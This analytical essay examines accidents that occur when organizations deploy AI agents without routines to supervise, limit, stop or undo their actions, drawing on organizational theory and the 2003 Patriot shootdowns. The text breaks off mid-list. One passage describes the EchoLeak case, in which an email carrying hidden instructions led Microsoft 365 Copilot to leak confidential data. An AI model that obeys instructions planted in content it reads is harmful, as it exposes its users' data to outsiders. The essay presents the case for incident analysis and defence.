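# Accidents When Organizations Deploy AI Agents Before They Have the Routines to Run Them

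## Why organizations can buy automation before they can run it

Buying a complex machine doesn't give an organization the ability to run it, which usually takes longer to acquire. The Soviet Union, for example, tried for decades to adopt aircraft carrier warfare and failed. China's navy had worked at it for two decades by 2018 and was only then becoming competent, according to the political scientist Michael Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He attributes the difficulty to operating the ship, launching and recovering its aircraft, and coordinating with the rest of the fleet.

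Companies, hospitals and armed forces face a similar gap between buying AI agents and being able to run them safely. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines with little human input between steps. A retailer's agent might read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and write the reply. An organization can rent such a system with a contract and a password, but it needs routines to run it safely. A routine is a practised, repeatable way of doing a task, such as a check before new software goes live, a handover between shifts or a drill in restoring lost data.

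Routines are part of what economists and political scientists call organizational capital. This term covers the skills, procedures and working arrangements that let an organization get value from a technology, and they do not come with the purchase. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier research on an American car plant, where workers on the line noted problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to change the production process. Any company can buy whiteboards, but the plant benefited from them because its workers routinely wrote down problems and its managers routinely acted on what they read.

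An organization deploys an automated system prematurely if it starts using it live without a routine for supervising, limiting, stopping or undoing the system's actions. Political scientists and economists have each developed a theory that helps explain how this happens.

### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* to explain why some military innovations spread faster than others, and why some states try to adopt an innovation and fail. He attributes both to how much money and reorganization an innovation requires of its adopters.

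He calls the amount of money needed to adopt a technology its "financial intensity". It depends mainly on the price per unit and is lower for technologies that also have civilian uses. Railways spread fast in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted them, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long.

The demand for reorganization is a demand for organizational capital, which Horowitz describes as "a virtual stockpile of change assets", visible in a military's doctrine, education and training. Since nobody can observe that stockpile directly, he uses three indicators, which the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* lays out with the method of coding each:

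- Critical task focus is how narrowly an organization defines its job. An organization with a broad definition should find it easier to take up something new. The US Marine Corps defines its objectives more widely than the US Army does. Horowitz codes this indicator from internal documents.
- Spending on experimentation is the share of effort that goes into trying out disruptive ideas. He codes it from budgets.
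- Organizational age stands for rigidity. For states, Horowitz counts the years since a change of regime or the loss of a major war, an approach that draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that long-stable societies grow rigid.

Horowitz uses the characteristics of the first actor to master an innovation to estimate how much organizational capital it requires. An actor's adoption capacity is the money and organizational capital it has available. Adoption should succeed if both exceed what the innovation requires, but an actor short of either may try and fail. When the requirements are higher, fewer actors try and the innovation spreads more slowly.

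An organization can afford a new technology without being able to reorganize around it, and in several historical cases access to the hardware did little to determine who used it well. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and then used it mostly to carry spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

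When an innovation is cheap but requires much reorganization, the theory predicts that weak and new actors can compete with strong ones, because almost anyone can afford it. Established actors are expected to struggle because they have more to unlearn. The theory also predicts that whoever masters the innovation first will keep the lead for a long time, since rivals cannot buy the reorganization they need.

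Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) used suicide bombing as the test case for this combination. The tactic costs little, but it required existing groups to change how they recruited and trained. Older organizations such as the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it in the short or medium term. The Colombian group FARC reportedly tried and failed. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s and still sent its people to learn from Hezbollah, because the knowledge it needed was tacit.

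AI agents also appear to be cheap but organizationally demanding. Horowitz cautions that his theory needs adapting before it is applied to AI, because it explains the spread of whole ways of fighting, and he regards AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon. Two of his observations still apply. An AI system can be expensive to build, but once it exists it is software and spreads easily. Technologies with commercial demand also spread faster than purely military ones. A company that rents an agent avoids the cost of building one, but it still has to decide what the agent may access or change, who watches it and how to reverse its mistakes. If so, agents should spread widely and quickly, and the ability to run them well should lag behind, most of all in long-established organizations.

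Horowitz's theory fits AI agents badly in one respect, because it divides actors into those that have adopted an innovation and those that have not, and sets a high bar for adoption. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that his standard for aircraft carriers excludes France, which operates the *Charles de Gaulle*, and proposes treating success as a matter of degree. The middle of that scale matters most for AI agents. A company that runs an agent in its live systems with only half of the necessary routines is neither a non-adopter nor a successful adopter. The same review criticizes the theory for assuming that states cannot foresee their own limitations. That assumption seems weak for governments buying submarines, but it may fit a firm trying out a cheap subscription, which has little reason to study its own readiness first.

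### The dispute over organizational age

The age indicator has drawn the most detailed criticism. Gilli and Gilli re-examined the suicide-bombing case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz answered them in January 2015 on H-Diplo, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and international relations, and Gilli and Gilli replied in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

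Horowitz's data cover 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which adopted the tactic. He measured a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that lasted one year therefore has an age of 23 if it was founded in 1983 and 1 if it was founded in 2005, though in either case it had no time to grow rigid. Gilli and Gilli argue that the measure captures the era in which a group began. Of the 41 adopters, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was already famous, and some may have formed to use it.

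Gilli and Gilli also argue that size would be a better sign of rigidity than age. The business theorist Clayton Christensen, whose vocabulary Horowitz borrows, wrote about the trouble large firms have with disruptive products, and gave examples of old firms that coped and young ones that did not. Their last objection is that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. To account for this, they added a rough measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group faced. With it included, age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

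Horowitz replied that his theory draws on a wider literature than Christensen's work, especially Rebecca Henderson's research into makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. He wrote that the theory should be tested by whether a group formed before or after an innovation's debut, not by its size, because only the earlier groups had built habits without the innovation. He reran his analysis with a different measure of age and without the groups that had disbanded before 1987. He also objected to the substitute measures because armoured vehicles have little to do with the static targets of most suicide attacks, the vehicle data stop in 2001, and the size categories are so coarse that a group of 100 members counts the same as one of almost 1,000.

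His point about debuts is reasonable as theory, but it does not fix the problem with the statistics. Gilli and Gilli note that a group founded after the debut has also seen more examples to imitate, so the new tests cannot separate the effect of flexibility from the effect of exposure to those examples. Their criticism mostly applies only to the age indicator and to this one case. Gilli and Gilli say that organizational obstacles slow the spread of military innovations in general, and they had reached that conclusion about drones in separate work.

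An organization's age is therefore weak evidence of its readiness to run AI agents. A two-year-old start-up may rehearse its recovery procedures more often than a forty-year-old bank does. Buying an agent shows that a company wanted one and could pay for it, but not that the company can run it.

A related problem is circularity. The Yale Review of International Studies points out that Horowitz never defines organizational capital precisely, so a careless user of the theory can infer that a state had enough of it because the state succeeded. Explanations of accidents can be circular in the same way, since it is easy to find a missing routine after a disaster. Whether a deployment was premature therefore has to be judged by what the organization had in place before anything went wrong.

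### The economists' account

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying computers in ordinary firms. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, And The Demand For Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) used detailed data on individual firms and found that information technology, the reorganization of work, and new products and services are complements, meaning that each raises the return on the others. Computers are therefore worth more in a firm that has reorganized its work than in one that hasn't. Economists call the new procedures and services that a technology's users have to devise for themselves "co-inventions".

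Co-inventions take time and effort, and standard accounts record them badly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the effect for general-purpose technologies such as electricity or computers, which have uses across the whole economy. Firms that adopt such a technology divert people into redesigning processes and training staff. Statisticians count those people's hours as an input but do not count the new procedures as an output, so measured productivity falls below the true figure. Later the procedures help to produce goods, and statisticians count the goods as output but do not count the procedures as an input, so measured productivity rises above the true figure. The error, plotted over time, dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

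At a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each make one unit of goods a year. The firm buys new software and assigns ten of them for a year to write procedures and train the others. Afterwards all 100 make goods again, and with the software and the procedures they make 115 units a year. Suppose the procedures contribute as much as five extra workers would.

| | Before | Year of preparation | Afterwards |
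|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers preparing procedures and training | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods made | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured productivity (goods ÷ workers) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Productivity with procedures counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

In the year of preparation, the firm appears 10% less productive, although its workers made ten units' worth of procedures as well as 90 units of goods. Afterwards, its measured productivity gain is 15%, but the true gain is about 10% because the firm is using the equivalent of 105 workers.

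Suppose a rival buys the same software and skips the preparation. All 100 of its workers keep making goods, so its measured productivity stays at 1.00 while the careful firm's falls to 0.90. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote about national statistics, but a manager who watches quarterly output sees the same effect, and for the first year the firm that did not prepare looks more productive.

Intangible investment connected with computer hardware and software is large. After adjusting for it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. In an earlier version, the 2018 working paper, they estimated the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004 and described the effects of AI as small but growing.

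### AI in American factories

In the pure form of the J-curve, the dip is a measurement error and nothing goes wrong inside the firm. McElheran and colleagues tested whether firms that adopt AI also suffer a real loss. Working with the US Census Bureau, they added questions about AI to a mandatory survey of about 28,500 factories for 2021. The questions covered six business functions, such as quality control and maintenance, and particular technologies, such as machine vision. A second dataset followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth figures up to 2021.

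Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. The researchers combined the plants' answers into an index of how intensively each used AI, and controlled for size, industry, equipment, management practices and many other factors. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, machinery and other inputs combined. Comparing the same firms over time, between 2012 and 2017, gave a loss of around 2%.

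A third method gave a far larger estimate of the harm. Well-run plants may be more likely to choose AI, which would hide some of it. To correct for this, the researchers used a factor that they expected to make a plant more likely to use AI without otherwise affecting its productivity. The factor was the plant manager's report that lack of AI expertise was not an obstacle. With this method, one standard deviation more AI lowered productivity by about 44% and annual profit by about $11 million, roughly what an average plant earns in a year.

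The direction of the result is well supported, since all three methods give the same one, but the 44% figure is not. Its standard error is wide enough to allow anything from about 13% to about 65%, and it applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on whether expertise seemed to be available, about 3% of the sample. Managers who report no lack of expertise might also be overconfident, and run worse plants for that reason. One finding partly counters this explanation. Among workshops making one-off products and plants in single-plant firms, those whose managers gave the same report neither used more AI nor had significantly lower productivity, which is hard to reconcile with a general effect of overconfidence.

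The plants in this 3% were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitalized and 48% less likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters. They seem to have been plants where somebody felt able to use AI even though much of the groundwork was missing.

Other results point to real disruption. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, a sign that the stages of production were becoming less coordinated. These plants also bought more robots and employed fewer people.

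The losses fell mainly on plants at least 25 years old. Among these plants, those with AI use one standard deviation higher scored 0.83 standard deviations lower on structured management, which covers practices such as setting targets and tracking performance. The difference was concentrated in the monitoring of production, where ordinary workers less often reviewed performance figures or knew the plant's targets. McElheran and colleagues conclude that older plants dropped practices through which they had used the knowledge of people on the line, as the car plant did with its whiteboards. But the estimate compares plants in 2021 and does not track changes within a plant over time.

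The decline in management practices explains about a third of the older plants' loss according to an April 2025 draft of the study, and roughly half according to the December 2025 version. Both use the same coefficients, but the draft divides one logarithmic loss by another, while the later version divides percentages. A third is the safer figure because logarithmic losses add up to the total and percentage losses do not. Both versions also take their estimate of what good management is worth from other research, including a field experiment in Indian factories.

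These findings partly address the weak point in Horowitz's theory, which is that age alone proves little. The researchers measured firms' practices as well as their age, and found that the practices had weakened where the losses were greatest. They also found the later rise of the J-curve. Among firms that survived to 2021, those that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker, although the researchers warn that selection probably inflates this result.

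The survey predates AI agents and covers systems that predict and recommend, along with some that steer robots and vehicles. Cost was the most common obstacle in 2021, named by 43% of plant managers, while 12% named lack of expertise. A department that can rent an agent avoids much of the cost but still has to do the same organizational work.

### Poor returns and accidents

Neither theory includes accidents among its outcomes. In Horowitz's theory, a failed adopter lacks a capability and falls behind its rivals. In 2018 he warned that the United States might repeat the Royal Navy's experience with the carrier and fall behind in using a technology it had helped to invent, a concern that naturally leads to arguments for faster adoption. In the economists' theory, a firm without the right procedures earns less from its investment for some years. An accident appears in their data only as lost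 output, and may not appear at all if it harms a patient or customer.

The theories also treat organizational capital as a single stock, but the risk of an accident depends on which routine is missing. If a company never trains its staff to use an agent, the agent may sit idle and earn a poor return. Another company may train its staff well but never practise restoring its data, and enjoy excellent returns for a year before the agent deletes the data. Until the deletion, a measure of productivity would rank the second company as the better adopter.

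## Which kinds of accident missing routines should produce

Predicting which missing routines lead to which accidents requires some understanding of how people and automated systems fail together. Researchers have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in power stations, aviation and the armed forces.

### The person left in charge

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the remaining tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and that automation makes people worse at both.

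Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth moves, but one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and cannot easily tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal operation. They need to know the current state of the process too. Manual operators used to arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

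Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and decide faster than the person can follow. The person can then judge only whether the results look acceptable, and may have no good basis for that if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

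The remedy depends on how quickly a failure develops. Bainbridge thought operators could shut down a process manually if it can run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued against building the process at all. For slower failures, operators need regular hands-on work or practice on a simulator. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

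She also noted a concern that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later staff would lack. Similarly, a company that gives an agent to its experienced clerks could supervise it well for a few years, then lose that ability as the clerks leave.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument about industrial plants that draws on other people's experiments. Her points about attention and speed apply directly to an employee who approves an agent's refunds, but her points about manual control apply only loosely.

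### Whether good organization can prevent accidents

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory. He argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two terms. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that people cannot see or immediately understand. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part rapidly alters many others. When a system has both properties, small faults combine unexpectedly, and the damage spreads before the operators understand it.

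Perrow called these events normal accidents because they follow from the nature of the system, though he accepted that they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also saw a dilemma in how to organize the work, because tight coupling calls for central authority and strict obedience to procedure, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise.

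A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead at organizations that did dangerous work and seldom failed. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied American aircraft carriers, which Horowitz used to show how hard organizational capital is to acquire. They found that the Navy performed very well with young, largely inexperienced crews. Half the officers left each year, and a ship had to rebuild its working organization from scratch about every eighteen months.

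Researchers in this field, known as the high-reliability school, attribute such records to constant training, attention to small problems, duplicated checks and letting front-line staff make decisions. On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing.

The high-reliability researchers held that practices like these can keep a complex, tightly coupled system free of serious accidents. But Perrow held that such a system will eventually have an accident however well people run it, and that duplicated checks can make one more likely by adding complexity and encouraging people to take risks.

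*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both camps misjudged the systems they discussed. Perrow rated whole industries as tightly or loosely coupled, although engineers choose much of the coupling in each design. Air traffic control, a favourite example of the high-reliability school, is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The Berkeley group studied carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather. The sailor only has authority to call off a landing, which is almost always safe on a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

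Leveson and colleagues consider each side partly right about duplicated checks. Duplication protects against random failures of single parts, but not against design errors. Before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last flight, decision makers were reassured by a second rubber seal behind the first, but when the first seal failed, it led the second to fail too. Accidents can also happen when every component works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander's software treated a normal signal from the unfolding legs as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

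So a company that buys an AI agent chooses some of the danger itself. It can let the agent change customer records directly, or it can loosen the coupling by having the agent put changes in a queue that a person releases once an hour. A second AI model that checks the first is a duplicated check, and will help less if both models make the same mistakes.

The high-reliability studies are weaker evidence that routines will be enough for AI agents. The organizations studied used stable technology that they understood almost completely, whereas an agent's supplier may replace the underlying model within months. The researchers also chose organizations for their good records, so nobody knows how many others had the same habits and failed. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later retrospective on the field, Roberts acknowledges that the units the researchers first studied were not necessarily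 representative even of their own larger organizations.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, forecasts what amounts to a normal accident with agents, through the mechanism Perrow described. He expects some software companies to make agents the first responders to faults in their live systems and let them carry out repairs. The agents will fix many faults, but eventually they will try to repair one they cannot handle and make it worse before any person joins in. The engineers will then have to understand the original fault and the agents' changes together, perhaps while the agents are still making more.

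### How practice drifts from the written rules

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. In his book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an army officer and organizational researcher, explained the accident through practical drift, which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

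ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* sets out the stages. Planners write strict rules because they assume each group's actions will immediately affect the others. On most days the groups work largely separately, so the rules seem excessive, and people adapt them to get the job done. Each uneventful day makes the adapted rules more normal. Meanwhile, each group assumes the others still follow the original rules. Then a rare event makes the groups depend on each other, and that assumption turns out to be wrong.

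In Iraq, the written order required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any allied aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reports that nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exception. An official exception is a milder departure than the rule-breaking Snook had in mind, but the effect was the same, because one group had changed its practice while another still relied on the written order.

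Drift from written procedure creates two problems for organizations that deploy agents. An employee whose manual requires reading each action before approving it may start approving actions unread after a thousand correct ones. Staff may also have been doing more than the manual requires, in which case developers who build an agent from the written procedure will leave out any unwritten habit that used to catch errors.

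### Six types of failure

Each missing routine, whether for supervising, limiting, stopping or undoing a system's actions, should produce its own kind of accident. Limiting covers both what the system may touch and which changes to it may go live. Snook's work suggests another kind of accident, in which the organization unknowingly removed a working check.

| Failure type | What goes wrong | Missing routine |
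|---|---|---|
| Lapsed supervision | A person is formally in charge but lacks the training, information or time to intervene | Regular practice in taking over, and a workload that leaves time to look |
| Excess authority | The system acts on permissions broader than its task needs, often ones granted to a person | A review of permissions, task by task, before the system gets access |
| Uncontrolled change | A change goes live without the checks that would have caught its fault | Release checks, such as testing, a second reader and a gradual rollout |
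| Failed stop | People see the problem but cannot halt the system before serious harm | A rehearsed halt, and staff who know they may order it |
| Failed recovery | Nobody can undo the harm, because backups or fallback procedures are missing or went down with the system | Separate backups, and drills in restoring from them and working without the system |
| Lost informal check | The new system removes an unwritten step by which people used to catch errors | Observation of how staff really do the work before anyone automates it |

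Bainbridge described the problem of lapsed supervision. Excess authority and uncontrolled change are partly coupling problems. Broad permissions connect an agent to parts of the business unrelated to its task, and a change released everywhere at once leaves no unaffected part to fall back on. In a failed stop, people lack the kind of authority that a carrier sailor has to call off a landing. Unlike the other routines, recovery does not require anyone to predict the cause of an accident. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink.

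One accident can involve several types. Lapsed supervision and failed stop are the easiest to confuse; they differ in whether anybody noticed the problem in time to act. Some accidents fit none of the six types, because an agent can do harm even when the organization has every routine and follows it.

### A simple model of harm

The routines matter more as systems get faster, and a short formula shows why:

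harm per hour = actions per hour × chance that an action is wrong × share of errors not caught in time × loss per uncaught error

The following figures are invented for illustration.

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 20 | 2,000 |
| Chance that an action is wrong | 1% | 0.2% |
| Errors per hour | 0.2 | 4 |
| Share caught in time | 90% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors per hour | 0.02 | 2 |

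The agent is five times as accurate as the clerk but lets through 100 times as many errors. If each error causes the same loss, the company must catch 99.5% of the agent's mistakes to bring its hourly harm down to the clerk's.

The clerk and the agent each make one uncaught error per thousand actions. A company that replaces 100 clerks with this agent would therefore have the same number of uncaught errors as before, but harm grows if it uses the agent to do far more work than its staff did. The pattern of errors may also change, because a hundred clerks make different mistakes at different times, while an agent with a faulty instruction can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts.

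Human review alone is unlikely to catch 99.5% of errors. One reviewer who checked every action would have 1.8 seconds for each and would find a mistake in one of every 500. People's attention fails at this sort of task. Checking a random tenth of the actions would catch at most a tenth of the errors. The company could add automatic checks, slow the agent down or limit the damage from each error. If a cap on refunds cut the loss per error by 99%, expected harm would fall as much as if the share of errors caught rose from 50% to 99.5%.

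Each type of failure changes one part of the formula. Lapsed supervision and lost informal checks reduce the share of errors caught. An uncontrolled change can suddenly raise the chance of error in every action. Excess authority and failed recovery increase the loss per error.

For a failed stop, the number of actions completed before the halt equals the action rate multiplied by the time it takes to stop the system. If stopping takes 15 minutes, the clerk completes five more actions and the agent 500. That time includes finding someone with authority to order the halt, so a rehearsal may shorten it more than better software would.

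The formula treats its terms as independent, but a faster agent leaves people less time to catch each error. It also relies on averages, which are little help in assessing an agent that can delete a whole database in one action. For such an agent, permissions and backups matter far more than the hourly rate.

### Tracing an accident back to the organization

An investigator usually starts with the harmful action and has to work backwards. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision, and the organization's influence.

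Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt the idea of a chain of causes to AI agents. They call the causes closest to the harm cognitive errors, meaning visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that agents think as people do. Contextual factors lie behind these errors and include the task, the information the agent receives and the tools it can use. System factors come from development and design, such as the training data, the standing instructions and the software that passes information between the model and its tools.

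Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The cognitive error was that Copilot followed the instructions, either because it couldn't tell them apart from the user's requests or because it could and complied anyway. The context was a mailbox that Copilot could read and an outsider could write to. At the system level, the surrounding software blocked neither the malicious email nor the disclosure.

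Ezell and colleagues include the deploying organization's decisions among other factors instead of giving the organization its own category. The clearest example is "excessive tool access", where an agent has more tools than its task needs. To trace this factor to a missing routine, an investigator has to ask who granted the access and whether anyone was supposed to review it. For EchoLeak, the investigator would ask who decided that one assistant should read both outsiders' email and confidential files.

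Public reports rarely contain the answer. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep records of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and permissions, and a log of changes to the system. Many companies delete such records quickly to save money or protect privacy, and some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing by default.

### The danger of circular explanations

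People looking back at an accident can find many gaps. Official inquiries into the Black Hawk shootdown, for example, identified more than 130 mistakes. If an accident itself counted as proof that routines were missing, the theory would explain nothing, because no accident could contradict it.

Both older schools ran into this problem. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents, a "possible circularity". An early definition from his opponents counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organization still in business would qualify. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or the long decline in crashes proves his opponents right, but neither theory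 was precise enough to settle the question.

The solution is to record an organization's routines separately from its accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the blog Understanding Society, lists practices such as continuous training, learning from near misses and simulating failures. An outsider could score all of these before an accident. After an accident, the best substitute is evidence that already existed, such as a permission list or the date of the last restoration drill. Because of practical drift, proof that staff carried out a drill is more useful evidence than a manual that requires one. The comparison must also include organizations that ran similar agents without an accident, since many of them may lack the same routines.

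The theory would be weaker if organizations with and without the routines had accidents at the same rate when their agents did similar work at similar volume. It would also be weaker if the type of accident were unrelated to which routine was missing, for example if companies without restoration drills permanently lost data no more often than companies that hold them. If most serious accidents happened where staff had practised all the relevant routines, Perrow's account would fit better. If accidents became rarer as models improved while routines stayed the same, model quality would seem to matter more than the organization around it.

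Raw accident rates could mislead in either direction. Well-prepared organizations may trust their agents with riskier work, and they may notice and report more of what goes wrong. A better test is whether particular missing routines go with particular types of accident, since both problems affect that pattern less.

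## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Navy's Aegis

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. Its software is far simpler than a modern AI agent, but in one mode it fires without waiting for a person's approval. The Army relied on that mode without training its crews to supervise it, though an Army psychologist had warned of the danger in 1992.

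The psychologist was John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory, who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later helped investigate the shootdowns. The official inquiry reports are classified, so the public account depends heavily on him. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a personal history, in which he is partly judging whether his own warning was right.

### Two modes and a borrowed logic

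Patriot's computer labels each object on its radar as friendly, unknown or hostile. It bases the label on the object's speed, position, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats but cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Automatic mode is a form of supervisory control, in which a machine acts while a person watches and steps in when needed.

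An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. The United States briefly deployed Safeguard, which was designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, in the 1970s and gave it up under an arms treaty. Once a person approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer did almost everything else.

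The two missions call for different levels of caution. If *p* is the probability that an object is hostile, firing makes sense when:

*p* × loss from letting an attacker through > (1 − *p*) × loss from a mistaken shot

If letting a nuclear warhead through is a thousand times worse than a mistaken shot at the edge of space, Safeguard should fire at anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. If a mistaken shot there is as bad as a missed attacker, the threshold rises to 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why it can be reckless to reuse a sensible firing threshold from a different mission.

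Patriot's lower airspace also contains more ambiguous objects, so the computer is more likely to misclassify an object. Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode was close to all or nothing. Operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement while leaving the rest automated.

### How automatic firing became the default

Hawley took part in studies of Patriot up to its first deployment in January 1984. Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to fight. The early studies suggested that the software was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. The mode remained in the system because the Safeguard logic was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

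The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view. The Army had upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step, and crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army regarded the campaign as a triumph. Hawley also heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, though only as anecdotes.

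In 1992 he wrote a paper applying existing research on automation to air defence, and he urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, but he did not persuade them. After the war, as Patriot became more automated, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training, which reduced the organizational capital needed to run it.

The training that remained was the wrong kind. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, through fixed drills. A trainee could meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. Army investigators later made the same criticism.

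The Army also had evidence from a series of operational tests that the computer misclassified objects, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on human factors in the system. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not include warnings about it. Everyone assumed, without testing it, that operators would catch the errors.

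By 2002 the Army had reversed its original guidance. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a field manual from that year made automatic engagement the default. The manual's stated reason was that operators have little time to decide once the computer has classified an object as a ballistic missile.

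The deployment was therefore premature, judged by the evidence that existed before the accidents. The tests and the manual predate 2003. Hawley's paper is slightly weaker evidence because the laboratory published a version of it only in 2005, but a senior member of the Army's investigating team read the old report and told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley makes a narrower claim, that specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of error a badly prepared organization will make but very weak at predicting when or how often.

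### The two shootdowns

In the first accident, Patriot's computer classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew therefore believed their battery was under attack, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had less than ten seconds to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

Other safeguards had also failed. Later inquiries, summarized in New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), found that the Tornado's transponder had not identified it as friendly and that the battery lacked a piece of equipment that might have prevented the accident. The last check was the crew's judgement, but the crew had little time to use it because the computer had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, and crews must decide faster about missiles than about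 aircraft.

Commanders then tried to give people a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The second accident happened under this arrangement, and Hawley describes it in enough detail to follow step by step:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
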